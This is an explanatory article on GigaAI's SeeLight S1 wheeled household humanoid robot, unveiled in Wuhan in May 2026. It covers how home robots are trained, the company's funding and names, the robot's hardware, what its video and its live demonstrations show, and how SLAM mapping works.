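# The SeeLight S1, GigaAI's household humanoid robot unveiled in Wuhan in May 2026

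## What is a household humanoid robot, and why is a home hard for one?

The SeeLight S1 is a household robot with a head, a torso and two arms on a wheeled base. The Chinese company GigaAI unveiled it in Wuhan on 20 May 2026. *Robot housekeepers in China set to enter homes in trial* (Chen and Liu, 2026) shows it hanging out clothes at the event. GigaAI planned to put 100 units into employee housing later that month, according to eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots*.

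A household humanoid like the S1 has a human shape only in its upper half, and Stuff's *Chinese robots to be deployed in households* (2026) reasonably calls it a "wheel-based humanoid". The human shape is useful because people build kitchens and wardrobes to suit their own height and reach. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) say the humanoid's advantage in a home is that it fits into human spaces.

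Legs matter less in a home. A two-legged robot has to keep its balance while it leans over a bed or lifts a laundry basket, whereas a wheeled base is stable on its own. Wheels also use less energy. Rivière and Denain put the running time of wheeled robots at 10 to 20 hours and that of the best four-legged robots at two, though these figures are for robots that travel rather than do housework. A Chinese business news report, 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, notes that wheels cope badly with slopes and rough ground, cannot climb ordinary stairs, and need open floor to turn in. Several makers have chosen wheels despite these limits. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) describes a wheeled two-armed robot from LG Electronics, and a Chinese model, the T1, that rolls on wheels indoors and switches to four legs for grass and gravel.

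### An appliance, a factory arm and a home robot

Many homes already have a robot vacuum. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a November 2026 review by Lan, Li and colleagues, observes that a robot vacuum works reliably because its task never changes. A factory arm does harder work under a similar restriction. Rivière and Denain give the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Engineers program the motion and arrange the factory so that each frame arrives in the same place, and they have to redo much of that work when the product or the layout changes.

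A general-purpose home robot is supposed to handle an open-ended range of requests, involving objects its maker has never seen. Lan and colleagues imagine a household asking the robot to get the living room ready for guests but leave the children's puzzle on the table. The household has named one object out of perhaps fifty, so the robot must work out where everything else belongs, in what order to move it, and when the room counts as ready.

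### How such a robot learns a chore

Nobody can program all of that movement by movement, so makers train neural networks instead. The common design is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Given a view of the sink and the words "put the mug in the dishwasher", it produces a stream of commands for the arm and gripper. Developers usually start with a network that can already relate pictures to text and adapt it to output actions, according to *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the paper on GigaAI's latest robot-control model.

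A world model instead predicts what the robot's cameras will see next. From one picture of a shirt on a bed, it might generate a clip in which the robot's arms fold the shirt and another in which they push it aside. *GigaBrain-0* (2025), an earlier paper in the same series, uses a world model to generate different futures from one starting image with different text prompts, and adds the results to the training data.

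Real examples mostly come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. An operator might steer the arms through loading a dishwasher while software records every movement. Teleoperation can also mean an operator taking over when a customer's robot gets stuck, and the difference matters when a company describes its robot as autonomous. Recording is slow. Lan and colleagues cite DROID, a dataset of about 350 hours of robot activity that took 50 people twelve months to collect.

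Learning from demonstrations means training the network to reproduce the movements in such recordings. After enough recorded towel folds, it outputs similar movements for the next towel. Ye and colleagues note that the demonstrations limit what the network can learn. If no recording includes a towel that has slid to the floor, the network has no example to follow when that happens.

Reinforcement learning gets around this by training on the robot's own attempts. The robot tries to put a shirt on a hanger, a scoring rule rewards the attempts in which the shirt stays on, and training makes the successful movements more likely. This works best when attempts take little time or labour. Lan and colleagues report that a four-legged robot can learn to walk over uneven ground in about twenty minutes when thousands of simulated copies practise in parallel. With a real shirt, someone or something has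 to take it off the hanger after every attempt.

Developers usually combine these methods in two stages. Pretraining uses data from many robots and many tasks, such as those involving drawers, dishes, boxes and clothes. Post-training then concentrates on particular tasks, such as folding trousers and putting them in a wardrobe with one model of robot. There is decent evidence that pretraining helps. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, in which a pretrained and then specialized model matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task.

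An out-of-distribution test measures how well a robot handles objects, rooms or task combinations that were absent from its training data. For example, a robot trained on white hand towels in a laboratory might have to fold a striped bath towel in a stranger's bathroom. Scores on familiar material can greatly overstate this ability. According to Lan and colleagues, VLAs that scored above 90% on LIBERO, a simulated set of manipulation tasks, dropped to around 50% on a version with altered conditions. A system in which OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra wrote code to direct a VLA and other tools has since reached 94% on the altered version.

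### Why homes are hard

Factories offer fixed routes, predictable lighting and repetitive tasks. In a home, China Daily notes, chairs move, toys appear on the floor, pets wander through, and the cup that was in the kitchen yesterday is in the bedroom today. Rivière and Denain write that nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying new pans or a different duvet. They regard coping with new objects and arrangements as the main bottleneck for home robots, and one that factories can largely avoid by design. Wang Feili, an analyst at UBS Securities, told China Daily that industrial uses would probably grow first, over three to five years, with the home a more distant market.

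Even small changes can make a robot fail. 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese technology report, gives the example of making a bed, where a motion that worked before can fail because of any one of a different bed height, a narrower gap beside the wall or a corner of the quilt hanging somewhere new.

Cloth is also hard to handle because, unlike a plate, it changes shape whenever the robot touches it. *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, a post by the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, explains that a towel has no fixed geometry to memorize and no single correct place to grasp, and that a slight slip of one finger can make it bunch up. The robot therefore has to keep looking and correcting throughout the fold.

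A robot's cameras also can't capture everything it needs to know. The cup may be behind a cereal box, and even when it is in plain sight, a camera can't directly measure how heavy or slippery it is. People judge this by touch and correct their grip within tens of milliseconds. Finding an object is only the first step. On HumanCLAW, a benchmark set in houses, the best of nine AI models found its target in 64.9% of attempts and completed the task in 16.8%, according to Lan and colleagues.

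People and pets can change what a robot needs to do while it is already moving. If someone says "the blue one" just as the gripper closes on the red cup, the robot has to break off, confirm that its arm has stopped, look again and make a new plan. It has even less time to react to a cat crossing the floor. A home keeps changing while the robot computes, and some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone. Many published tests hide the first problem by pausing the simulation while the model computes its next step. In one comparison that Lan and colleagues report, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks with changing surroundings when the simulation paused and 17 when it kept running.

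### Moravec's paradox and the dancing robot

Li Yonglu, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes household chores as an example of Moravec's paradox. The paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) cites Li's explanation, from the Chinese magazine Vista, that playing Go or solving mathematical problems can be easier for AI than grasping objects or folding clothes. Li concludes that many chores that look simple are among the hardest for robots to take over, and that this has led people to reconsider the value of domestic labour.

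Recent results support his view. Lan and colleagues cite a test in which leading AI coding agents, controlling a real robot arm, needed about 30 minutes for tasks that a person finishes in 20 seconds. Their review suggests that software is easier for AI because it can be read directly as text, a program can check the result automatically, decades of examples exist, and a test environment can be copied and reset at will, none of which is fully true of a kitchen.

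That explanation limits the paradox to a somewhat narrower set of physical tasks. Walking is physical too, and robots can learn it in minutes in simulation, so chores are difficult less because they are physical than because they are hard to practise and their results are hard to check. Li also says that robots still struggle with judgment, understanding and reasoning. This may well be true, but it does not follow from the paradox, which is usually taken to mean that reasoning should be easy for robots.

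Zhu Zheng, GigaAI's co-founder and chief scientist, makes a different distinction, between a robot's "cerebellum" and its "brain". He told Shen and Du that dancing and flips rely mainly on the cerebellum, named after the part of the human brain that coordinates movement. Developers can train many of these skills by reinforcement learning in virtual environments, and the technology is fairly mature. A household robot depends on the brain because it must understand its surroundings, plan, carry out the plan and keep learning in homes that vary enormously. Zhu also runs the SeeLight brand, so he is placing his own product in the more difficult category.

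He has a good case about the dance. A rehearsed routine shows that the robot's motors are strong and quick, that it can keep its balance, and that its controller can follow a long sequence of movements. It doesn't test whether the robot could find a sock under a chair, pick up a wine glass without cracking it, understand a vague request or notice that it had failed. Lan and colleagues confirm that training in simulation has produced agile walking and whole-body control modelled on recorded human motion, but that these skills remain tied to particular tasks and bodies.

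The contrast between dance and housework oversimplifies housework, which needs both a "brain" and a "cerebellum". Rivière and Denain remark that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. That kind of control belongs to the "cerebellum", and it is far from mature. Lan and colleagues list precise handling and tasks that depend on contact among the weak points of systems built on strong general models. In HumanCLAW, the failures came from errors in tracking the body the models controlled, not from misidentifying the target. A chore can also be rehearsed like a dance, and a robot that clears the same table in the same flat every day may need very little of what Zhu means by a brain.

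### How autonomous home robots are now

The most informative recent trial comes from Figure, which rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and published its results in September 2026. Its robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. According to 华尔街见闻, the robots had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, a partly finished task scored nothing, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. Figure had collected no data in any of the homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots, but they had trained on the three chores elsewhere. The trial therefore tested performance with unfamiliar rooms and objects, and it provides little evidence about unfamiliar chores.

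The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, 凤凰网 reports. A model with the same training on the three chores, but without pretraining on Figure's large collection of human behaviour, succeeded 9% of the time. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees the result as progress, but with a substantial gap remaining between demonstrations and dependable housework. That seems fair, given that the company was testing its own robot and more than four in ten attempts failed.

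Robots do better at narrower jobs. Lan and colleagues cite Sunday Robotics' figure of 99.1% for folding laundry in homes new to its robot. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated laundry folding and bedroom tidying as validated in the laboratory, found significant limits in kitchen cleaning, plant watering and taking out the trash, and put cooking at an early research stage. They found that robots took two to ten times as long as people to do housework, but thought this mattered little if the owner could go out while the robot worked.

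Companies rely on people for chores that their robots cannot yet do alone. The American-Norwegian company 1X offers remote supervision by a company expert when its NEO humanoid does these chores. NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control, but in July Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that the hardware still needed reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores. In October, according to Lan and colleagues, MIT Technology Review found that NEO still needed a remote operator for most tasks.

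## Who is GigaAI, and what did it unveil in Wuhan?

GigaAI worked on self-driving cars before it turned to household robots. Huang Guan founded the Beijing-based company in 2023 and is its chief executive. He previously headed visual perception technology at Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for autonomous driving, according to *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months* (Dou, 2026), a report for the business news service Yicai. 智东西's *3个月狂揽35亿，全球顶配资本集体重仓极佳视界* (2026), a Chinese technology report that reads much like company publicity, adds that he has an engineering doctorate from Tsinghua University and worked earlier at the Chinese research labs of Microsoft and Samsung.

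GigaAI specialises in world models. Its DriveDreamer model generates simulated driving for developers of autonomous cars and is used by more than 30 carmakers and driving-technology companies, according to 智东西. GigaAI has since applied the same approach to robots, using its GigaWorld model to generate scenes and its GigaBrain model to control the robot. It licenses these models to other companies and sells its own robots, called SeeLight for homes and Maker for industry. Its stated goal is "physical AGI", meaning AI with general abilities in the physical world. Huang says GigaAI started work on world models before Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, the best-known Western researchers with start-ups in the field, according to China Money Network's *China’s GigaAI Leads World Model AI Startups in Race to IPO* (2026).

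GigaAI's plans so far involve more robots for factories than for homes. In April 2026 it announced that a toolmaking unit of the carmaker FAW would use Maker robots to unload boxes and carry goods around its factories. In June it agreed with Longsheng Technology, a car parts manufacturer in Wuxi, to deploy 1,000 Maker robots over three years, ten times the number of S1s planned for the first home pilot. Dou doesn't say how many of the robots are already at work.

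### Why some reports call Zhu Zheng the chief executive

Zhu Zheng, GigaAI's co-founder and chief scientist, is the S1's main spokesman. He is also chief executive of the SeeLight sub-brand, according to 中华网's *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), a promotional article. tech360.tv's *China Targets Household Chores with New Humanoid Robots* instead calls him chief executive of GigaAI.

Somebody probably left the words "of the SeeLight brand" out of the title. The tech360.tv article is a rewrite of a South China Morning Post report and cites the Wuhan newspaper Changjiang Daily for some of Zhu's remarks, so the title had passed through several publications. It doesn't reflect a change of chief executive, since Yicai named Huang in that role in June and Gasgoo's *GigaAI Completes Joint-Stock Reform, IPO on the Agenda?* (2026) did the same in September.

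### One company, several names

GigaAI's Chinese name is 极佳视界, or Jijia Shijie in Latin letters. "Jijia" means "excellent" and sounds a little like "giga". "Shijie", as the company writes it, means "field of view", but it sounds exactly like the Chinese word for "world". This probably explains why China Money Network calls the company "Jijia Vision" while Chen and Liu, writing for China Daily, call it "Hubei Giga World Robot Co". The news digest *wuhan debuts shiguang s1 home humanoid robot* (ypyl, 2026) leaves the name untranslated as "Hubei Jijia Shijie Robotics". Sharma, in an article for the gadget site Homecrux, calls the manufacturer "GigaBrain", which is the name of its robot-control model. Several unrelated companies are also called GigaAI, as Stuff found when it tried to look up the robot.

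The names that begin with "Hubei" refer to a company in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, rather than the one in Beijing. Chen and Liu describe Zhu as the Wuhan company's co-founder and chief scientist, the same positions he holds at GigaAI, and name Ye Yun as a partner and its vice-president for research and development. The Wuhan company is therefore almost certainly GigaAI's local arm, but Chen and Liu don't say who owns it, and neither Yicai nor Gasgoo mentions it. It could be a wholly owned subsidiary or a joint venture with local investors. Its ownership may determine which company is liable if something goes wrong with a family's S1.

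The robot's Chinese name, Shiguang (拾光), literally means "picking up light" and sounds the same as the Chinese word for "time". According to 中华网, the name expresses a wish that families will get back the time they spend on housework. SeeLight is the English brand name, and people address the robot as Xiaoguang, or "little light".

### Funding

GigaAI raised 3.5 billion yuan ($518 million) over about three months in 2026. Dou lists 1 billion yuan in a pre-Series B round in March, 1.5 billion in a Series B1 round in April, and 1 billion in a Series B2 round that the company announced on 15 June. GigaAI said it was worth more than 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) after these investments. The B2 investors included Lion Partners Capital of Singapore, the China-Belgium Direct Equity Investment Fund and the car parts maker Wanxiang Qianchao.

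The company had been raising much smaller sums months earlier. Its A1 round in November 2025 was on the order of 100 million yuan and came from Hubble, Huawei's investment arm, and a second fund, according to 香港商報's *極佳視界發布通用雙足人形機器人Maker L01 曾獲華為哈勃投資* (2026). In July 2026, Huang told reporters at an AI conference that another round was nearly complete at a valuation of about $3 billion, which would be about double the June figure.

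GigaAI completed the March and April rounds, worth 2.5 billion of the 3.5 billion yuan it raised, before it unveiled the S1, so the total is not a clear measure of investors' confidence in the robot. Investors may have seen it privately, but they were also buying into a driving-simulation business and a line of factory robots. The company said it would spend the June money mainly on data and algorithms, its foundation model, and expanding its robot business in both homes and factories.

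GigaAI may go public. In July, China Money Network reported that the company was in talks to list in Hong Kong before the end of the year. GigaAI responded to similar reports by saying that the media had misinterpreted Huang's remarks. In September it nevertheless became a joint-stock company, which Gasgoo describes as a mandatory step before a listing, and took the registered name Beijing GigaAI Technology Co., Ltd. Gasgoo also mentions reports, unconfirmed by GigaAI, that it would apply by the end of 2026 and debut in the first half of 2027. The possibility of a listing gives GigaAI good reason to announce ambitious products and early dates.

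### The launch on 20 May

The launch took place at a technology event in Optics Valley, Wuhan's high-tech district, according to Sharma. GigaAI's partners were the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre and the Hubei Humanoid Robotics Industry Alliance. The centre is a provincial initiative that opened in Optics Valley in June 2025, according to 人民日报海外版's *探访湖北人形机器人创新中心* (2026). GigaAI and the centre had already teamed up in October 2025 to build what they called a data factory, a facility for collecting and processing the recordings used to train robots.

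The partners' role in the S1 itself is less clear. eWeek writes that GigaAI developed the robot with them, while tech360.tv mentions them only as collaborators in the unveiling. The province is keen to promote its robot industry and may have little reason to clarify what they contributed.

Besides the live laundry demonstration, a company video showed the robot chopping vegetables, frying eggs, loading a washing machine and making a bed. A video is weaker evidence than a live demonstration because the company chooses what to film and which attempts to keep.

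At or around the launch, GigaAI promised free trials to Wuhan families, especially those with elderly members, children or pets, after the pilot in high-tech workers' housing. Zhu wanted to halve the hardware's cost by June 2027. GigaAI also planned to release a new control model, GigaBrain-1, in the third quarter of 2026. According to ypyl, the company had not yet announced a retail price or a date for mass production.

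The English-language coverage of these plans has fewer independent sources than the number of articles suggests. tech360.tv and Stuff both relied on the South China Morning Post, and Sharma drew on two other technology sites. When such articles agree, they may be repeating the same original report.

### The hardware

China News Service reporter 武 (2026, *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验*) saw the S1 at work in a 150-square-metre apartment in Optics Valley on 5 June. The robot was 1.67 metres tall, with a rounded body and two arms that ended in grippers. It moved smoothly and almost silently on its wheeled base. It took up less than one square metre of floor and could run for eight hours on a two-hour charge.

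Eight hours is enough for a day's chores, though it falls short of Epoch AI's range for wheeled robots in general. "Less than one square metre" is harder to judge, because it could describe a base 60 centimetres on each side or one 95 centimetres on each side, and only the smaller would pass through most doors. The test apartment was large, but GigaAI wants the next version to suit narrow corridors and small flats, which suggests that the current base is too big for many homes.

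Grippers are a sensible choice for a first model because they are simpler and usually sturdier than hands with fingers. They can hold a plate or pinch the edge of a shirt. Tasks that require shifting an object within the hand are harder, such as turning a key or unscrewing a small cap while holding the bottle in the same hand.

Almost nothing is public about the sensors. 武 reports that the robot scans a new home to make a three-dimensional map, so it must be able to judge distance, but it could do this with a laser scanner, depth cameras or ordinary cameras with suitable software. It is also unclear whether the robot can stop before it touches someone. According to tech360.tv, Zhu said that a "compliant control mechanism" makes it freeze when it encounters a child or a pet, while Sharma writes that it halts if it accidentally makes contact with a person or pet. Stopping on contact requires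 only sensing an unexpected force on the robot's body, whereas stopping beforehand requires recognizing a toddler in time, even one who approaches from behind.

The published descriptions also omit the robot's weight, its top speed, the number of joints in its arms and how much it can lift. Without the last figure, readers cannot tell whether the S1 could carry a full laundry basket or a pan of water. The descriptions leave out which onboard computer the robot uses and whether it depends on an internet connection. A robot that sends its camera images to a remote server raises privacy concerns and may stop working when the connection fails.

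GigaAI does publish such figures for at least one of its robots. When it released the Maker L01, a two-legged model for research and competitions, in August 2026, it listed a weight of 42 kilograms, a 518 watt-hour battery, 31 joint motors and a top speed of four metres per second, 香港商報 reports. The L01 can run, jump and do somersaults, skills that Zhu assigns to the "cerebellum". GigaAI may have provided these details because researchers who program their own robots need them more than families do. The S1's weight also seems worth publishing, because the robot works around small children.

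### Is the S1 the same machine as the Maker H01?

The S1 closely resembles an older GigaAI robot, the Maker H01. GigaAI unveiled the H01 in November 2025 and delivered the first one to the Hubei innovation centre two months later, according to Gasgoo's *GigaAI Begins Large-Scale Deliveries*. The company intended it for industrial, commercial and domestic use. In June 2026 Stuff looked for the S1 on GigaAI's website and found only the "extremely similar-looking" H01, which was also listed without strength or weight figures.

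None of these reports says the S1 and the H01 are the same machine. Dou and 智东西 both list them as separate products, the S1 for the home and the H01 for industry. But the difference may be mainly branding. A three-year-old company would save a lot of money and time by using one design for both, and the H01 was already supposed to work in homes six months before the S1 appeared. However, unloading boxes in a car factory might well require stronger arms than folding shirts. Most likely, the robots share a basic design and differ in some parts, but only GigaAI could confirm this.

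The answer matters because GigaAI ran its published tests on the H01. If the S1 has the same arms, grippers and cameras, those results should be a reasonable guide to what it can do. Different hardware would make them less informative, because a model that controls one robot well can do worse on another with a different reach or camera position.

### The SeeLight S2 and GigaBrain-1

In June, within three weeks of the launch, Zhu told Shen and Du that GigaAI would release a replacement, the SeeLight S2, in the third quarter of 2026. Zhu said it would have a smaller base, a longer battery life, a wider working range for the arms and better algorithms. It would work better in compact kitchens and bathrooms and could fetch things from high places. 武 gives numerical targets for the next version but doesn't call it the S2.

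| | SeeLight S1 | Target for the next version |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Under 1 square metre of floor | 60% less volume |
| Battery life | 8 hours | 70% longer, or about 13.6 hours |
| Working range of the arms | Not published | 40% larger, reaching up to 2.2 metres |

The first target, a 60% cut in the base's volume, would reduce its floor area by only about 46% if GigaAI shrank the base equally in every direction. A smaller base also makes it harder to keep the robot from tipping over when it reaches for a high shelf, and leaves less room for a bigger battery. GigaAI may have good solutions, but it was promising to make several conflicting improvements within months.

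The S2 does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. In June, 智东西 reported that families would be able to reserve a "founder's edition" when the robot launched in the third quarter. In late August, 中华网 was still promoting the S1 and did not mention a successor. It reported that GigaAI was partnering with Red Star Macalline, a chain of furniture malls, to try out robots as greeters and guides and perhaps open showrooms. A September Gasgoo article on GigaAI's products and plans did not mention the S2 either.

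GigaBrain-1 is software, although Sharma seems to have mistaken it for the next robot and wondered whether it would appear at a trade show or on Kickstarter. Its status is less certain than the S2's. According to 智东西, GigaAI's June timetable scheduled GigaBrain-1 for the third quarter, with GigaBrain-2 and GigaBrain-3 to follow within a year. In August GigaAI instead published GigaBrain-0.7, whose number suggests that version 1 was not yet ready. GigaAI may have released GigaBrain-1 later in the autumn, but there is no clear evidence that it did.

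## Which chores has it been shown doing, and can it cope with a changing home?

GigaAI's promotional video shows the S1 doing far more housework than reporters have described it doing in person. The video follows the robot through a whole day, according to China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026), another printing of Chen and Liu's article. In the morning the robot makes the bed, warms bread in the microwave, stir-fries tomatoes and eggs, pours milk and puts the food on the dining table. After the family leaves for work, it loads the washing machine, tidies the bathroom, cleans the toilet and sanitizes its grippers with wet wipes. It then hangs out the laundry, folds it once dry, straightens the sofa and tea table, feeds the fish and waters the plants.

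eWeek and tech360.tv both describe launch footage that also shows the robot chopping vegetables and opening curtains. Most of the other chores in the footage are on China Daily's list too, so China Daily may have been describing a different cut of the same film.

### What the video shows

If the footage is genuine, the S1's body can do these chores. Its arms can reach both a toilet and a clothes rail, and its grippers can tilt a container of milk slowly enough to pour it. Wiping the grippers with wet wipes is sensible because the same grippers handle food, but a quick wipe may not get them clean enough to cook with.

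The video is much weaker evidence that the robot could do all this for a family. China Daily doesn't report how many takes GigaAI filmed, whether it sped up the footage, whether a person controlled the robot, what staff prepared beforehand, or how often the robot failed.

The number of takes matters because a day of housework involves many jobs in a row. China Daily lists 14, counting the wet wipes as one. If the robot succeeded at each job 90% of the time, and a failure at one had no effect on the others, it would complete all 14 only 23% of the time (0.9 to the power of 14). To complete them all half the time, it would need a success rate of about 95% on every job. A film crew can avoid this problem by repeating each job until it works and joining the good takes.

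Playback speed could hide how long the robot takes. At ten times normal speed, a ten-minute fold would last one minute on screen. Shen and Du relay media reports from people who had tried robot housekeeping. Tidying four books could take more than five minutes and folding one garment more than ten, and a robot sometimes spilled water when it reached for a mug. eWeek's *China’s GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* (2026) presents these as limitations of the S1, but Shen and Du don't name the robots involved. The figures are a reasonable warning about household robots in general but weak evidence about the S1.

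Viewers also can't tell from the footage whether the S1 is acting on its own or an operator is steering its arms remotely, as operators do for 1X's NEO. Touretzky (2025), in *first humanoid home robot*, a message to a mailing list on AI education, recommends a Wall Street Journal video about NEO that discusses the remote operators openly, so viewers can at least interpret what they see correctly. He describes the operators as an interim measure until 1X has enough training data for real autonomy.

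Preparation is harder to spot. Staff could have left the microwave door ajar, picked a stiff shirt that hangs easily, or moved the fish food into a tub that suits the gripper. This would be normal in an advertisement, but in a real home the family would have to do the preparation.

In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist warns that it takes a long time to get from a successful lab video to a product a company can sell. He notes that Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. He has nevertheless shortened his estimate for the arrival of home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, and he thinks they would be easier to make safe as arms on a wheeled base.

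### Breakfast in the model apartment

The June demonstration in Optics Valley is better evidence because GigaAI let a reporter watch. Two S1s worked at the same time in the apartment of about 150 square metres. Shen and Du report that on the command "Xiaoguang, please prepare breakfast", one robot fetched bread from a counter, microwaved fried chicken and served both in less than eight minutes. Its other jobs were to clear the table and load the dishwasher. The second robot took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe.

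| | Promotional video | Model apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | Warms bread, stir-fries tomatoes and eggs, pours milk, serves | Fetches bread, heats cooked chicken, serves |
| After the meal | Not mentioned | Clears the table, loads the dishwasher |
| Laundry | Loads the washer, hangs out clothes, folds them | Empties the dryer, folds clothes, puts them in a wardrobe |
| Bedroom and living room | Makes the bed, straightens the sofa and tea table | Not mentioned |
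| Bathroom | Tidies up, cleans the toilet | Not mentioned |
| Fish and plants | Feeds the fish, waters the plants | Not mentioned |

The live breakfast was much easier than the filmed one. Someone had already cooked the chicken, so the robot didn't have to handle hot oil, raw egg or a pan that slides when pushed. The account doesn't mention bed-making or toilet cleaning. GigaAI may have run out of time, but companies usually show the press the chores they trust their robots with most.

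The only timing in the account is eight minutes. Heating a plate of chicken in a microwave takes perhaps two minutes, which would leave up to six for handling a few items. Most people would be quicker, but the robot's speed hardly matters if they are in the shower while it works.

A visitor can rule out sped-up footage and would probably notice if staff kept stepping in, but an operator elsewhere in the building is harder to rule out. Zhu Zheng told Shen and Du that the robot was not following "pre-written scripts" and that it interprets a request, plans the steps and carries them out. That describes an autonomous robot, but it doesn't explicitly exclude remote help when something goes wrong. The account also omits where the food was at the start, whether the robots had rehearsed that morning, and how many earlier breakfasts had failed.

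Using two robots made the demonstration more impressive but not much more informative, because making breakfast and doing laundry require little coordination beyond staying out of each other's way. It would be more useful to know whether each robot could do the other's job. If GigaAI trained one for the kitchen and the other for clothes, a family with a single S1 might get only half of what the visitors saw.

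### A month of practice in one flat

The two robots learned these chores in less than a month of on-site training, according to Shen and Du. Stuff takes this as a sign that they are meant to be easy to train. A month is quick for a robotics project but would be very slow for an appliance. If every home needed the same training, GigaAI would have to spend up to a month in each one before the robot could do these chores.

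Shen and Du don't explain what the training involved. Most likely, operators steered the robots through the chores many times and GigaAI then post-trained the control model on the recordings. A robot trained this way has seen the same microwave from the same angles, with its door opening the same way at the same height. It may have learned to decide where to reach based on irrelevant details, such as a blue tile beside the handle. In a stranger's flat, the microwave might have a dial instead of buttons and stand on top of the fridge. The wardrobe might have sliding doors, and many families have no dryer.

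In *GigaBrain-0*, GigaAI's researchers write that most robot data comes from the same narrow set of scenes. To get more variety, they recorded 1,182 hours of their own data across 3,100 square metres, about twenty times the floor area of the Wuhan apartment. The locations included private homes, hotel lobbies and warehouses, and some tasks took place in layouts that kept changing.

They also used their world model to make about ten altered versions of each real clip, with different materials, colours and lighting. This can teach a network that a table may be white or walnut. But each version keeps the original arrangement and movement, so the table never appears in a new place. A separate technique shifts the camera's viewpoint, which is closer to what happens when a robot stops half a metre to the left of its usual spot.

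Ye and colleagues found that GigaBrain-0.7, even with far more data, did worse when the objects, the scene and the combination of steps all changed at once. A robot in an unfamiliar home faces all three changes together. Figure's trial in 30 rented homes tested this directly for a few chores, but the Wuhan demonstration did not.

Some of what the robots learned during the month, such as how to shake out a crumpled sleeve, should carry over to other homes. They might need a week in the second flat and only an afternoon in the tenth. GigaAI could show whether this happens by publishing how long the robots needed in each new home.

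A cleaning service in Shenzhen deals with this difficulty by sending each customer a professional cleaner along with a robot, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen's home-cleaning robot service grabs overseas attention* (2026). The robot wipes tables, picks up debris, ties up rubbish bags and helps to fold bedsheets, while the cleaner does the work that needs judgment. These robots enter a different home with every booking, which the Wuhan pair didn't have to do, but their jobs are narrower and a cleaner is there to step in.

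### What Ye Yun claims

Ye Yun, the Wuhan company's vice-president for research and development, told China Daily that the S1 can adapt to the layouts of different homes. He said that when someone rearranges the furniture, the robot looks at its surroundings again, adjusts its actions and completes the task. He also said it keeps working until it finishes, even when people deliberately disrupt it.

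China Daily reports no test of these claims. The claim that the robot "keeps working" when disrupted is the easiest to believe, at least for small disturbances. If someone pulls a shirt out of the gripper and drops it back on the bed, a robot whose control model keeps checking the cameras will detect the shirt's new position and reach for it again, without any memory of the home. But if a child walks off with the shirt, the robot should stop or ask, and continuing regardless could make it a nuisance or even a danger.

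A robot may need more than good vision to adapt to a changed layout. While folding clothes in the bedroom, it can't see that someone has moved the dining table, so it has to detect the change later and update its stored information about the flat.

Ye said this ability is a key difference between the S1 and conventional devices that rely on fixed programs. Factory arms do rely on fixed programs, but many robot vacuums already map a home and plan their routes around what they find. The S1 has the harder task of using a changed map while carrying a plate.

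### How a robot keeps track of a home

The standard method is simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a map while working out its own position on it. The two tasks depend on each other because the robot can place a wall correctly on the map only if it knows where it was when it saw the wall, and it needs the map to work out where it is.

SLAM software therefore estimates both together. In mathematical terms it looks for the most probable combination of a path x and a map m, given all the sensor readings z and wheel movements u so far:

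p(x₁, …, xₜ, m | z₁, …, zₜ, u₁, …, uₜ)

When the S1 enters a flat for the first time, it would estimate how far it has travelled by counting the turns of its wheels. But wheels slip on tiles and rugs, and the errors add up. If the robot misjudged its heading by two degrees, it would be 17 centimetres off course after five metres, which is enough to hit a door frame.

To correct this, the robot can use a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface in hundreds of directions, producing an outline of the room from where the robot stands. The software shifts and rotates that outline over the map it has already drawn until the walls line up, and the best fit gives the robot's true position. It then adds anything the map lacked, such as the far side of the kitchen counter. When the robot returns to the hallway where it started, it recognizes the place and can correct the small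 errors it made along the whole route.

Cameras can do a similar job by tracking landmarks. TP-Link's *MagSlim 激光雷達導航*, a product page for robot vacuums, describes models that photograph the ceiling and other landmarks. According to the page, they are less precise than models with a spinning laser and can't work in the dark. A spinning laser makes a vacuum taller, but the added height matters little for a robot 1.67 metres tall.

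Once the robot has a map, it can plan routes. In its robot documentation, Lenovo divides the SLAM software into mapping, localization and navigation. The navigation part plans a path to a target and corrects the robot when it strays.

A map of this kind shows where the robot can't drive, but not which obstacle is the dining table. SLAMTEC's *Born for Embodied Intelligence*, an advertisement for a mapping sensor, argues that robots need to recognize objects as well as shapes. This is right, because a robot can't obey "put it on the table" if it only knows where walls and obstacles are. SLAMTEC advertises a module that can recognize more than a hundred objects and label them on the geometric map, producing what engineers call a semantic map.

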